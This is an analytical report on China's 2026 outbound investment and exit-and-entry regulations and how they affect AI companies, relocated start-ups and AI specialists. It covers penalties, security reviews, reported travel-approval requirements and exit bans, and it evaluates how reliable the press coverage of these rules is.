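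Unlike the security analysis in the 2017 rules, the new review does not depend on an application for approval. Han Kun explains that officials can open one even where the investor had nothing to file, and can examine investments already held. Charltons adds that selling a foreign subsidiary, or even moving it within the same group, may lead to a review. Han Shen Lin, China country director at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Reuters that the rules are mainly meant to stop Chinese firms from selling strategic assets to foreigners, not to stop them from buying such assets.

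The article does not specify what endangers national security, how long a review may take or which deals the parties must report. In July HSF Kramer (2026) said the article deserved investors' attention more than any other part of the regulation, because the scope of the review was still undefined. The inbound review, by contrast, has published stages and time limits, and parties can consult the office beforehand. According to Han Kun, parties to an overseas deal that needed no filing had no formal way to ask for clearance. The firm advised them to approach officials informally and keep a record of their own risk assessment.

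Some lawyers and companies disagree about how big a change the regulation is. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026) says the existing system of approval and filing remains in place. A Chinese venture capital executive interviewed by the consultancy Risk Advisory called the regulation a fundamental change because it removes many of the grey areas that technology companies had relied on. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the forms did not change on 1 July but a completed filing no longer settled whether an investor could keep or sell the business.

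### Countermeasures and the decrees of April 2026

Articles 23 to 25 concern foreign governments and companies that put Chinese investors at a disadvantage. Article 23 allows the commerce ministry to investigate barriers that investors meet abroad, and the government can respond by restricting trade with that country. If a state discriminates against Chinese investment, Article 24 allows China to put the people and organisations that designed or carried out the policy on a sanctions list. Article 25 covers foreign companies and individuals who break off normal business with Chinese parties or unreasonably restrict investors' rights. China can bar them from trading, investing or entering the country, and can extend these measures to organisations they control.

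Mayer Brown warns that a foreign company may set off Chinese countermeasures simply by complying with another country's restrictions on Chinese investors. An American AI company might face such countermeasures if it forced out a Chinese shareholder because the US government insisted.

The State Council had issued two related decrees in April. Order No. 834, on the security of industrial and supply chains, took effect on 7 April, according to Freshfields. Order No. 835, according to Charltons, targets what China regards as improper claims of jurisdiction by foreign states. Reuters reported that the decrees took effect immediately and without warning, and that they let Beijing impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies who help enforce foreign sanctions against China. These exit bans are aimed at sanctions compliance and are unrelated to AI expertise.

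Officials from China's commerce and justice ministries and the NDRC presented Order No. 837. They called its countermeasures protective and defensive, and said the measures would not affect normal market transactions.

### Penalties, and which of them reach Article 13

Articles 27 to 29 attach penalties to five kinds of breach. The percentages are shares of the amount invested.

| Breach | What officials can order | Fine on the investor | Fine on responsible individuals |
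|---|---|---|---|
| Making a prohibited investment | Stop, sell the shares and assets, surrender illegal gains | 0.5–1% if the investor disobeys | 50,000–100,000 yuan |
| Skipping approval or filing, or submitting false materials | Correct the breach and surrender illegal gains; otherwise stop and sell | 0.1–0.5%, rising to 0.5–1% if not corrected | 20,000–50,000 yuan |
| Getting approval or filing through bribery or deception | Lose the approval and illegal gains; stop and sell if already invested | 0.1–0.5%, or 0.5–1% if already invested | 20,000–50,000 yuan |
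| Obstructing a security review or disobeying its decision | Correct the breach, surrender illegal gains, remove the danger, stop and sell | Amount not stated | None stated |
| Competing unfairly with other investors | Correct the breach | None stated | None stated |

For the first three breaches, officials can also refuse the investor's applications for up to three years or ban the investor from investing abroad for one to three years. They can impose the same ban if someone who obstructs a review endangers national security, or if unfair competition causes harm.

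Take a company that puts 500 million yuan into a foreign AI developer without filing the investment. Officials order it to put the matter right, confiscate any illegal gains and fine it between 0.5 million and 2.5 million yuan. If the company does nothing, the fine is between 2.5 million and 5 million yuan, and it has to stop the investment and sell its stake by a deadline. The managers responsible risk 20,000 to 50,000 yuan each, and the company may be unable to invest abroad for one to three years. (Xie and colleagues give the maximum fine as 10% of the investment, which would be 50 million yuan here. The regulation sets it at ten per thousand, or 1%.)

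These fines are small for a large company. They may be even smaller for a start-up, because they depend on the amount invested rather than the business's later value. If a founder invested 1 million yuan in a Singapore company that later sold for billions, the maximum fine would be 10,000 yuan, unless officials also counted technology contributed with the cash and valued it highly. The forced sale, the ban and the confiscation of gains are more serious. The regulation does not explain how to calculate illegal gains, so it is unclear whether the whole sale price could count.

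None of these penalties is tied to Article 13 by name. Article 28 refers to the security review in Article 15, and Article 29 refers to the rules on competition in Article 17. Han Kun nevertheless writes that Article 13 provides a separate basis for punishing evasion of the export rules. Getting from Article 13 to an actual penalty takes an extra step, and the step depends on the technology:

- If China prohibits its export, Article 27 probably applies. The 2017 list of prohibited investments, which Charltons say is still in effect, includes those that use technology barred from export. Officials could order the investor to stop and sell.
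- If its export is restricted and the investor has no licence, the 2017 list does not clearly cover the case. Article 30 then applies, which tells the competent authority to deal with breaches of other laws under those laws. For restricted technology, that leads back to the penalties in the older export rules.

An investor who hid the technology transfer when filing could also face the penalties for submitting false materials. If the transfer raised a security concern, officials could open a review under Article 15 and punish anyone who disobeyed the resulting decision.

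The personal fines in Article 27 apply to the managers in charge and to "other directly responsible personnel", which Han Kun believes could include staff who drove a project forward without formally deciding on it. A technical lead who set up an unlawful overseas laboratory might therefore be fined. The offence would be the investment, however, and the same person could attend a conference abroad without breaching Order No. 837.

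### A relocated start-up sold to a foreign buyer

Suppose a founder living in Beijing develops an AI agent through a company there. The founder sets up a second company in Singapore, transfers the software to it, moves 20 engineers there and closes the Beijing office. American funds invest, and a year later all the shareholders sell the Singapore company to an American buyer.

The regulation clearly covers the move itself. Freshfields argues that putting technology of Chinese origin into a Singapore holding company is already an outbound investment under Article 2. That seems right, because the founder or the Beijing company contributes an asset and gets a stake in a foreign business. The Beijing company would have to file the investment. If the founder held the shares personally, the rules for individuals would apply. Article 13 would require a licence for any restricted technology that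 went with the software or the engineers, and the data laws would govern any user data.

Article 15 covers the disposal of assets and rights connected with an overseas investment, so it applies to the founder's sale of shares if that sale may affect national security. Lawyers disagree about the rest of the transaction. Charltons says the review concerns offshore assets originally acquired as a Chinese outbound investment. Han Kun also looks at whether a Chinese company or person made the investment or owns the asset. On this narrower view, American funds that sell their own shares are not disposing of a Chinese investment, but blocking the founder's sale might be enough to stop the deal.

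Morrison Foerster goes further, writing that officials can review purely offshore transactions wherever the companies are registered, and now have express power to treat a series of steps as one arrangement. No clause in the regulation expressly grants this second power, so it would have to come from the word "indirectly" in Article 2 and the rules on reinvestment in Article 33. Freshfields expects officials to look at where engineers developed the technology and how it left China, and cites the Manus order as evidence. That order shows how the NDRC thinks, but it applied the foreign investment rules, which have a different scope.

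Officials' power to undo a completed sale under Order No. 837 is also less clear than reports suggested. Reuters described the regulation as a comprehensive legal basis for doing so, and Mayer Brown points to Article 28. But Article 28 applies only when someone refuses to cooperate with a review, gives false information or disobeys a decision. It lets officials order the offender to dispose of shares and assets, which is of little use against a founder who has already sold them. Officials would have to rely on their power to order "necessary measures" to remove the danger, whereas the foreign investment rules expressly require the parties to restore the situation that existed before the deal. Freshfields also says the penalties in Order No. 837 do not apply directly to foreign counterparties. The April procedure would probably remain the stronger tool against an American buyer, and the new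 regulation would give officials more power over the founder.

Article 15 could still apply to start-ups that left before July, even years earlier, because a new sale would be a new disposal. It is unclear whether officials can also reopen the original move. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that after a 2018 reform, the American committee that reviews foreign investment re-examined many closed deals and forced some buyers to sell. The firm asks whether China will do the same. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the treatment of existing offshore holdings was left to further rules.

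The regulation is weakest when a founder takes only knowledge out of China. If an engineer emigrates, raises foreign money and writes new software abroad, no Chinese company has contributed an asset and there may be no investor inside China. Officials could argue that know-how gained in China is an asset. Morrison Foerster's reading, which includes technology and "other resources" contributed to an offshore company, is broad enough to allow that argument. But interpreting "asset" more broadly would bring an investment rule closer to restricting where people may work, which Article 2 does not clearly authorize.

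### What prompted the regulation

China planned to regulate outbound investment before the Manus affair, although many reports presented the regulation as Beijing's response to it. The State Council's legislative plan for 2025 already called for a law on outbound investment, and Meta announced its purchase of Manus only on 29 December of that year. The justice ministry then consulted more than 100 organisations in three rounds, according to the official account in Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). A State Council meeting approved the text on 17 April 2026, according to both Freshfields and Reed Smith (2026), and the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the purchase ten days later. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation on 5 May, and the government published it on 1 June.

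The order therefore did not cause the regulation, though the sale may still have influenced it. Officials had been investigating the sale since January, so the people finishing the draft presumably knew about it. Geopolitechs notes that neither the text nor the official explanation mentions a particular deal, but that major Chinese regulations have often followed prominent cases. The review of later "disposals" in Article 15 would make sense as a response to the Manus sale, but equally as a response to a general worry about companies leaving. Without earlier drafts, nobody outside the government can tell when that wording was added.

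The officials who explained the regulation to Xinhua said that ministry rules were no longer adequate as geopolitical risks rose and international competition grew fiercer. They said China needed higher-ranking legislation to protect investors and their lawful interests, to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development, and to match high international standards for trade and investment. They hardly mentioned companies leaving, and presented the regulation as part of China's opening to the world. Article 5 accordingly confirms that investors make their own decisions and bear their own risks.

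*Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter on Chinese politics, argues that the regulation gives the state tremendous power over all outbound investment and adds to its means of economic coercion. *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, rejects the charge that China is building an "economic fortress" to lock in capital and technology. It quotes the economist Tian Yun, who says the authorities are encouraging companies to invest abroad. Both sides can cite the regulation's text, but its promises of support are mostly general commitments to improve services, while its bans and penalties are specific.

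### The implementing measures of December

The regulation left many details to later rules, and the NDRC has since supplied some of them. On 21 August it published a draft to bring its 2017 measures into line with Order No. 837, according to Allen & Gledhill. The NDRC issued the final version, the Measures for the Administration of Outbound Investment, on 22 October. It has 76 articles and replaced the 2017 measures on 1 December.

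Companies need approval for sensitive projects and must file the rest, much as before. Global Times does not mention AI among the sensitive industries. It reports that the NDRC handles filings from centrally owned state companies and from local companies with projects of US$300 million or more, and that provincial authorities handle the others.

The measures count resident individuals as investors, as the regulation does. Ding and Zhang (2026) report in *新版《对外投资管理办法》今天发布 12月1日起施行* that investors can still use the established channels for buying foreign securities, including the trading link with the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rules are still incomplete for founders who want to own a foreign company directly, because the commerce ministry's separate 2014 measures were written for enterprises and the NDRC cannot rewrite another ministry's rules.

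The larger change is in what investors must report. China Briefing's *New China ODI Measures in Effect 1 December* (2026) describes wider reporting, filing and approval requirements for a broader range of investors. Wei and He (2026), writing for Xinhua in *《对外投资管理办法》发布 自12月1日起施行*, report that investors must now submit annual reports and tell the authorities about serious setbacks abroad, including when a foreign government demands technology or data from them or makes them give up shares or assets. The measures also tighten reporting of overseas reinvestment and require early reports on a few very large projects that could affect China's diplomatic relations.

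The NDRC presents the reports as a way to help investors in trouble. The government will also learn from them where Chinese-owned technology businesses are and who is trying to buy them, information it would need for a security review. An AI company under pressure from the US government to sell a foreign subsidiary would have to inform the Chinese government.

On 26 November, the NDRC issued 23 standard forms for these filings and reports. Neither Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) nor Global Times's coverage of the new measures mentions separate procedures for the security review or any company that officials have penalised under Order No. 837.

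## The reported requirement that leading AI staff get approval to travel

The evidence that some AI specialists must ask permission to travel comes from press reports, chiefly Bloomberg's of 26 May and 28 September 2026, and not from the investment rules. Both Bloomberg reports relied on unnamed sources, and no Chinese authority has published such a rule. Reports from 2025 describe milder controls, in which officials advised AI leaders not to visit the United States and DeepSeek stopped some of its own staff from travelling freely.

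### Advice and withheld passports in 2025

On Friday 28 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The date comes from a Reuters summary that Free Malaysia Today published the next day, *China tells AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). A fuller version in The Korea Times, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025), says the authorities feared that experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations. The Journal compared this with Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Donald Trump's first term.

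AI leaders could still travel, but they were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) likewise described warnings from local officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai rather than an official ban.

The Journal reported that the founder of a large AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing, which is direct evidence of official pressure. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He may have had other reasons to stay at home, and the advice concerned the United States, not France.

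In March 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) reported that company executives had forbidden some of the employees who develop DeepSeek's models from travelling abroad freely. It cited three people familiar with the company. Two other people said the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

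The Information thus attributed the travel restriction to the company and the screening of investors to the state. Retellings made this distinction less clear. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* links the restrictions to tighter government regulation of DeepSeek. It also says, citing The Information, that the parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* more cautiously says that nobody had confirmed whether management or the government was behind the restriction, or how many people it affected. The number was small in any case, since DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time.

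### The May 2026 report: from notifying to asking

Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* described a stricter requirement. Government agencies had begun telling people who do advanced AI work at private firms that they needed approval from "relevant authorities" before travelling overseas. The report gave as examples DeepSeek and Alibaba, an e-commerce group that also develops AI models. Those told included start-up founders, researchers and executives.

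The agencies were adding people to the list one by one, after assessing how important each was to the country. Seniority and employer could also count under Bloomberg's wording, but they were not the only criteria. By this description, a young engineer who knows how to train a leading model could be on the list while a more senior finance director at the same company was not. The older controls on state scientists and executives depended more on a person's post.

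According to Bloomberg, some engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval. The approval requirement matters even if officials grant every request. An engineer who only has to report a trip can send in the details and leave unless an official acts to stop the trip, while one who needs approval has to wait and may miss the event if the answer comes late.

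People on the list do not necessarily have to hand over their passports. Bloomberg mentioned passport custody only as a known practice at state-owned enterprises. The reported example of this at private AI companies is still DeepSeek in 2025.

Bloomberg's sources said the plan was not necessarily linked to Manus, although preventing technology leaks was a policy goal in both cases. Unlike the Manus founders, specialists on the list can ask for approval to travel and may well get it.

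Most of what an affected person would want to know is missing. Bloomberg could not establish how widely the restrictions would apply, what level of seniority they would reach or which roles officials might add. "Relevant authorities" could mean one ministry, several, or a local office acting for them. Bloomberg asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, but that does not show that the ministry decides the requests. There is no public information on these points either:

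- whether the specialist applies directly or through the company
- what the application must contain, and how long an answer takes
- how often officials refuse, and whether they give reasons
- whether anyone can challenge a listing, or leave the list by changing jobs

The approval requirement could be a light check on a few hundred trips or close to a general travel ban for a small group. The May report is consistent with either, and nobody outside the government can tell which is right because no refusal rate is known.

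### The September 2026 report: spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the restrictions now reached some specialists' families. According to a detailed summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *怕都跑去美國？* (Huang, 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives whose work officials regarded as vital to national security now needed government approval even for a short trip abroad. Agencies had also recently been explaining wider restrictions to well-known start-up founders and the heads of important companies in strategic fields such as AI.

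The inclusion of chip executives was also new, since the May report was about AI professionals. Huang cites Bloomberg as saying that the measures did not bar all restricted specialists and their relatives from leaving, and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every specialist's family.

According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get clearance for their relatives' trips. Beijing planned to lengthen the list over time. The coverage gives no figure more exact than "several", which suggests that in September the family requirement applied to few households or had only begun to spread.

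Officials have not publicly explained why relatives should need approval. Wu (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, also for Newtalk, says the aim is to keep specialists and their close relatives from becoming a channel for leaks, but names no official or document. Wu also relays outside speculation that the authorities would cite the families' safety but really want to stop whole households from fleeing. That motive is at least plausible. Few spouses or children could explain how to train a language model, but a specialist whose family is in China has a strong reason to come back. Such a requirement would therefore make emigration harder even if it prevented no leaks by relatives.

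It is also unclear who counts as family. The summaries mention spouses and children but do not distinguish young children from adult children with their own careers, or address relatives who already live abroad. A foreign spouse would raise a further legal problem, because the exit and entry law has separate grounds for stopping foreigners from leaving.

An executive at a well-known AI chip company in mainland China told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that the spouses and children of the company's restricted staff were unaffected so far, and that the children could still apply to study abroad. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report that only some families needed approval, but it rules out the broader claim that the relatives of every restricted specialist need it.

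### How good the evidence is

Many articles describe the travel approvals, but most retell Bloomberg's two reports without adding evidence. On the day of the May report, Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) summarised it and stated that the agency could not immediately verify it. Reuters had also found nothing to contradict the report.

Sing Tao's interview with its own source, the chip executive, is the best independent support. The executive said that the company had restricted staff with access to secrets, the executive included, for several years, and that even a trip to Hong Kong needed strict approval. This confirms that people in the AI chip industry work under such controls. But it is one anonymous person's account of one company, which may be private or partly state-owned. By that account, the restrictions also began years before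 2026, so the interview cannot confirm that officials began something new in May.

In 2025, The Wall Street Journal described AI leaders who had to tell officials about their trips. A year later, Bloomberg's sources described engineers who had gone from reporting trips to requesting approval for them. Together, the accounts make it plausible that officials took a method they had long used on state scientists and applied it to private companies as those companies became more important. The accounts are not fully independent, because Bloomberg cited the Journal's article.

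Nobody has published a notice, an application form or a refusal letter. None of these reports names a specialist who asked for approval under the new requirement and received an answer. Bloomberg's sources requested anonymity because the subject was sensitive, which is reasonable because passing on unpublished official instructions can be dangerous in China. But readers cannot tell whether the sources had seen a written order, received a telephone call or heard about it from a colleague. An instruction from one agency to a few companies could easily be mistaken for national policy by the time it reached a reporter.

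In May the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's faxed request for comment, and representatives of DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond either. In 2025 the State Council Information Office, which handles press enquiries for the government, did not immediately answer Reuters about the advice on travel to the United States. These non-responses are weak evidence for or against the reported restrictions. A company that confirmed them would be publicly discussing a sensitive government instruction, and one that denied them might be contradicted by its own staff.

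The retellings introduced mistakes of their own, most of which made the restrictions look broader or more formal:

- Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* opens by applying the requirement to people who work in AI at private firms in general. Bloomberg described selected individuals.
- The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* credits Bloomberg with reporting that top researchers at several companies were surrendering their passports. Bloomberg's text does not contain this. The article also moves the DeepSeek restrictions from 2025 to 2026, and it mentions "several thousand researchers" without a source for the number.
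- InternetUA and the South Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) date the approvals from the beginning of 2026. Bloomberg's May report gave no starting date, and Huang's "earlier this year" is probably closer to what Bloomberg wrote in September.
- Wu presents the family restrictions as a widening of the exit-and-entry regulation that took effect in September. The regulation does not make relatives ask for approval.

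*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), a short summary, avoids these mistakes by noting that applying the requirement to private firms was new and that the criteria remained unclear.

Chinese agencies have probably told some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies to get approval before going abroad. The evidence that their families were told the same is weaker, because the known accounts describe only a few notifications. There is no good evidence of a rule that covers everyone who works in AI, or everyone at any named company.

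### What law could require it

An unpublished instruction can still rest on a published law. There are at least three possible legal bases, and officials may be using different ones for different people.

Secrecy law is the closest match for a requirement to get approval before each trip. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires people whose posts involve state secrets to get approval before leaving China. Officials must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. The law classes these people as core, important or ordinary according to how much secret material they handle. It also restricts their travel and employment for a period after they leave the post. These rules can cover private companies that do classified work for the state.

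The chip executive's account closely matches this system. Sing Tao calls the restricted employees *涉密人員*, the ordinary Chinese and legal term for staff with access to secrets. An AI company with military or police contracts could have such staff, and any engineers among them would have needed approval long before 2026.

The secrecy law does not easily explain the whole of Bloomberg's list. The law applies to people whose posts involve state secrets, whereas Bloomberg's sources said that agencies selected people for their importance to the country. A brilliant researcher may know many trade secrets but no state secrets, because information becomes a state secret only when an authorised body classifies it. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its main models, so much of what its researchers produce is public. Officials could classify unpublished training methods, or give a company work that involves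 state secrets, but no report describes them doing so.

Article 12(5), the national security clause of the exit and entry law, is broader because it does not require the person to hold any secret. But it does not fully explain the reported requirement, because it provides for a ban, not a system of requests. A department could in theory bar someone indefinitely and lift the ban for each trip it approved. It could also leave the person free to travel and use the clause only if they ignored an instruction to ask for approval. That instruction would have no clear legal force of its own, but anyone who received it would know that a formal ban could follow.

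The requirement could also rest on the employer's authority. A company can refuse to send an engineer to a conference, deny leave or make approval for foreign travel a condition of a sensitive job. Officials could therefore ask a company to control its employees' trips without issuing an order to any of them. The employees might never learn whether the policy came from management or the government, an uncertainty The Decoder noted at DeepSeek.

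China's Passport Law limits this authority by forbidding any organisation to seize a passport unlawfully. A private company that keeps an employee's passport therefore needs either a legal basis or the employee's genuine consent, and consent may not be genuine if the alternative is losing a job. The employer's authority also explains little about founders, who often run the company and have no manager to ask. Bloomberg's list includes founders, so at least some of the approvals must work in another way.

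Companies have their own reasons to check foreign travel. Song and Guan advise technology firms to include travel checks in their export control procedures, with different checks for core technical staff, people on sensitive projects and those on routine business. They also recommend written records and clear limits on what a traveller may discuss. A company that makes an engineer fill in a form before a trip may therefore be following ordinary legal advice, and the engineer may not be on any government list.

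None of the three bases extends easily to relatives. A spouse who works as a teacher normally has no post involving state secrets, does not work for the AI company and poses no obvious danger to national security. Public officials may have to report when a spouse or child moves abroad or acquires a foreign nationality, according to Song and Guan, but the founder of a private company is not normally a public official. Herald Economy writes that China already restricted the families of people who handle key national technologies, so the practice may have precedents, but these would not give it a legal basis. The family requirement is the hardest part of the reports to connect with any published law.

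### Travelling without approval and being stopped at the border

News reports often use "travel ban" for both a trip that was not approved and a formal exit ban, which have different consequences. The reported approval requirement for AI specialists does not fully fit either category.

| | Approval by an employer | Reported approval for listed AI specialists | Formal exit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The organisation the person works for | Unnamed "relevant authorities" | An authority with legal power to impose a ban |
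| Published basis | Internal rules; secrecy law for some posts | None identified | Article 12 of the exit and entry law |
| What stops the traveller | Usually nothing at the border, unless the employer holds the passport | Unknown | Border officers |
| Result of leaving without permission | Usually internal discipline | Unknown | The person cannot lawfully pass the border |

An engineer at a private company might go to the airport with a valid passport but without the approval the company requires for foreign trips. If no authority has imposed an exit ban, Article 12 gives the border officer no ground to stop the engineer, though the company may later discipline or dismiss the engineer. Song and Guan's view that this is generally an internal matter concerns public officials, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a private employer, which has less authority over its staff than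 the state has over its own.

If the engineer's post involves state secrets, the same trip breaks the secrecy law as well as the company's rules, though the border officer may still not know that.

A founder on Bloomberg's list is in a less certain position. The government gave the instruction to ask, so leaving without approval is more than an internal matter, but the instruction is not yet an exit ban. If the agencies have given the list to the immigration authorities and a competent department has made a decision about each person, officers can stop anyone who lacks approval. The requirement would then work as a standing exit ban with exceptions. If the agencies have only telephoned the people on the list, the founder could probably leave but would risk a formal ban after returning and trouble for the company in the meantime. No published account describes border officers turning back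 a specialist for lack of this approval, so it is impossible to say which arrangement is in use.

The distinction matters even more for relatives. A listed executive's adult daughter has no contract with the company, so it cannot discipline her for taking a holiday in Thailand. Officials could put pressure on the executive, withhold the daughter's travel documents or ban her from leaving. A border officer would have a reason to stop her only if she were banned or lacked valid documents, and either would require a decision about her, not just her parent.

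## The exit-and-entry regulation in force since 15 September 2026

Order No. 841 lets government departments bar people from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules, and border officers enforce those bans. The order does not require anyone to ask permission before a trip. Unlike the reported travel approvals, it is a published text.

Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation in July. Most of its 19 articles cover matters such as safety warnings for travellers, false documents and the agencies that arrange visas and emigration. Song and Guan, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, confirm that it creates no new system of exit approval. Article 4 (exit bans), Article 6 (notice) and Article 3 (checks of travellers' information) affect AI specialists most.

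### Three grounds for an exit ban

The exit and entry law allows the State Council to add to its list of grounds by regulation, and Article 4 adds three. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation.

| What the citizen has done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Received administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after completing the penalty |
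| Engaged in unlawful or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Broken export control, technology import and export or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another competent State Council department | No limit stated |

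The ground for technology cases applies only if the person has broken a rule and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security.

Officials may not find either condition hard to meet. A ban for document fraud or illegal border crossing requires that the authorities have already punished the person with detention. A technology ban requires a violation, but Article 4 does not require an earlier fine, charge or court judgment, so the commerce ministry can decide for itself that someone has broken its licensing rules.

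The reference to "other" rules also leaves the list open. A separate commentary by Han Kun connects the ground with Article 13 of the outbound investment regulation, which covers technology that staff take abroad. On that reading, officials could impose an exit ban on a manager who organised an unlawful transfer of this kind.

The second condition requires only a risk of harm. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares this with Japan's "catch-all" export controls, which also depend on what may happen. Unlike Article 4, the Japanese controls stop shipments rather than people. Hamamoto writes for TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export control software.

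Ning Zhou of the law firm DLA Piper points out that technology bans have no fixed time limit. A department could impose one for a month or leave it open-ended. Article 4 does not require officials to review the ban later or lift it once the person has paid a fine.

The ground covering activities abroad could also affect technology staff. If an engineer illegally gave controlled technology to a company in another country, officials might decide that this had endangered national security. A provincial government could then impose the ban, which would run from the engineer's return to China.

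### Notice, and when officials may withhold it

Under Article 6, the authority that decides on an exit ban must promptly notify the immigration authorities, who carry it out. It must also inform the person in writing of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the available remedies. The article applies to all exit bans, including those imposed under the older law. Article 12 of that law required no notice, so the new requirement is an improvement, at least formally.

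Song and Guan write that the notice must come before the restriction. Article 6 does not settle this, because it covers people an authority has already decided to bar and sets no deadline for telling them. It also does not specify the remedies.

The authority need not tell the person of a ban if notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Border officers must follow the deciding authority's instructions on what to tell the traveller. Hamamoto notes that, on one reading, someone could learn of a ban only at the airport. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a report from the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, found that people already often discover their bans when they try to travel.

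The exception could cover most technology cases, because every ban on this ground involves a possible danger to industrial or technological security, which officials can easily present as a national security issue. A person who receives no notice may not know which department made the decision or what it believes happened, and so has little basis for a challenge.

### Checks on documents and electronic data

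Article 3 requires people who apply to leave, enter or stay in China to have true and lawful reasons. Immigration and visa officials may question them to verify their identity and reasons, and may demand documents, "electronic data" and other information. Travellers must cooperate.

Han Kun describes this as the first time that these checks have covered electronic data. Article 3 does not define the term. Song and Guan discuss it mainly in relation to government records, such as passport use, travel history and household registration, which officials can compare across databases. But Article 3 also lets officials demand data from the traveller, and its wording could cover an emailed job offer or messages on a phone. Officials may demand data only to verify the person's identity or reasons, so the article does not explicitly authorise a general search for technical files. Nobody has published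 rules on how far an officer may go.

If someone makes a false statement, immigration officials can refuse to issue a travel document or stop the person from leaving, even if the commerce ministry has made no decision and no technology rule has been broken. Organisations that write invitations or other supporting letters are responsible for their accuracy. An organisation can be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for a false letter, and an individual 5,000 to 10,000 yuan. The managers responsible also face fines.

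Article 5 covers foreigners and mostly concerns entry into China. Anyone who makes false statements in a visa application can be banned from entering for one to five years. Immigration officials can also refuse visas or entry to people on China's sanctions lists, such as the countermeasures list and the unreliable entity list. The laws behind these lists already allowed China to bar listed people from entry, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control organisation.

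### How the coverage differed from the text

Several reports made the technology ground look broader than it is. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) opened with a bar on "citizens deemed a potential threat to national technology security", and AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) opened with bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security. Both articles mentioned violations of the export rules further down, but someone who read only the first paragraph would think officials could bar anyone they considered dangerous.

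Asia Times (2026) changed the legal test by reporting that the regulation applies to citizens who violate the rules "or those who may endanger" security. This makes the two conditions alternatives, but the Chinese sentence has no "or" between them. Asia Times also wrote that these people "will be barred", whereas under Article 4 the departments may decide to bar them.

Other reports were more accurate. The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026) correctly described people who had violated the rules in ways that could endanger security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, also included the violation but made the test slightly too strict. It said the act must endanger security, when a possible danger is enough.

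The looser version also influenced commentary. *China’s New Border Controls and the End of the Reform-Era Bargain*, in the newsletter howardschinaexplainer, cites Reuters and concludes that officials may see an AI researcher who changes jobs as carrying strategic knowledge out of the country. But it also accepts that "the most alarmed claims run beyond the legal text".

Song and Guan explain most clearly that officials may stop someone under the new ground only if that person has committed a relevant violation, not solely because of their occupation or employer. This reading is sound, since working on language models at Alibaba, for example, does not break an export rule.

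CISTEC instead reads Article 4 as a clear basis for stopping people who may endanger national security, even if they have not broken a specific law such as the export control law. It mentions the ban on Manus's chief executive as background. The technology ground does not support this reading, because it requires a violation. But CISTEC's description closely fits a power that Chinese officials have had since 2013.

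### The older power that needs no violation

That power is Article 12(5), the national security clause of the exit and entry law, which does not require a violation. Song and Guan cite it as the existing legal basis for exit restrictions, so their reassurance about occupation and employer applies only to the new ground. If the commerce ministry cannot find a violation, it or another department could consider using Article 12(5). Nothing in that clause prevents officials from considering what a researcher knows or where the researcher plans to work.

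An incident three months before Order No. 841 took effect suggests that border officers were already stopping people on such grounds. On 9 June the wife and son of Yu Wensheng, a Chinese human rights lawyer, tried to cross from Shenzhen into Hong Kong. According to howardschinaexplainer, officers reportedly told them that their departure could "endanger national security", and briefly detained them. The account does not cite a legal provision, but the reason officers gave closely resembles the one in Article 12(5). The case had no reported connection with technology.

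Even if officials already had a broader ground for a ban, the new one gives the commerce ministry an explicit role and links a familiar type of offence to a ban. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) says Order No. 841 and the outbound investment regulation together provide an express legal basis for restricting travel in technology export cases. But only Order No. 841 contains the power to impose a ban, while the investment regulation supplies some of the rules a person might break.

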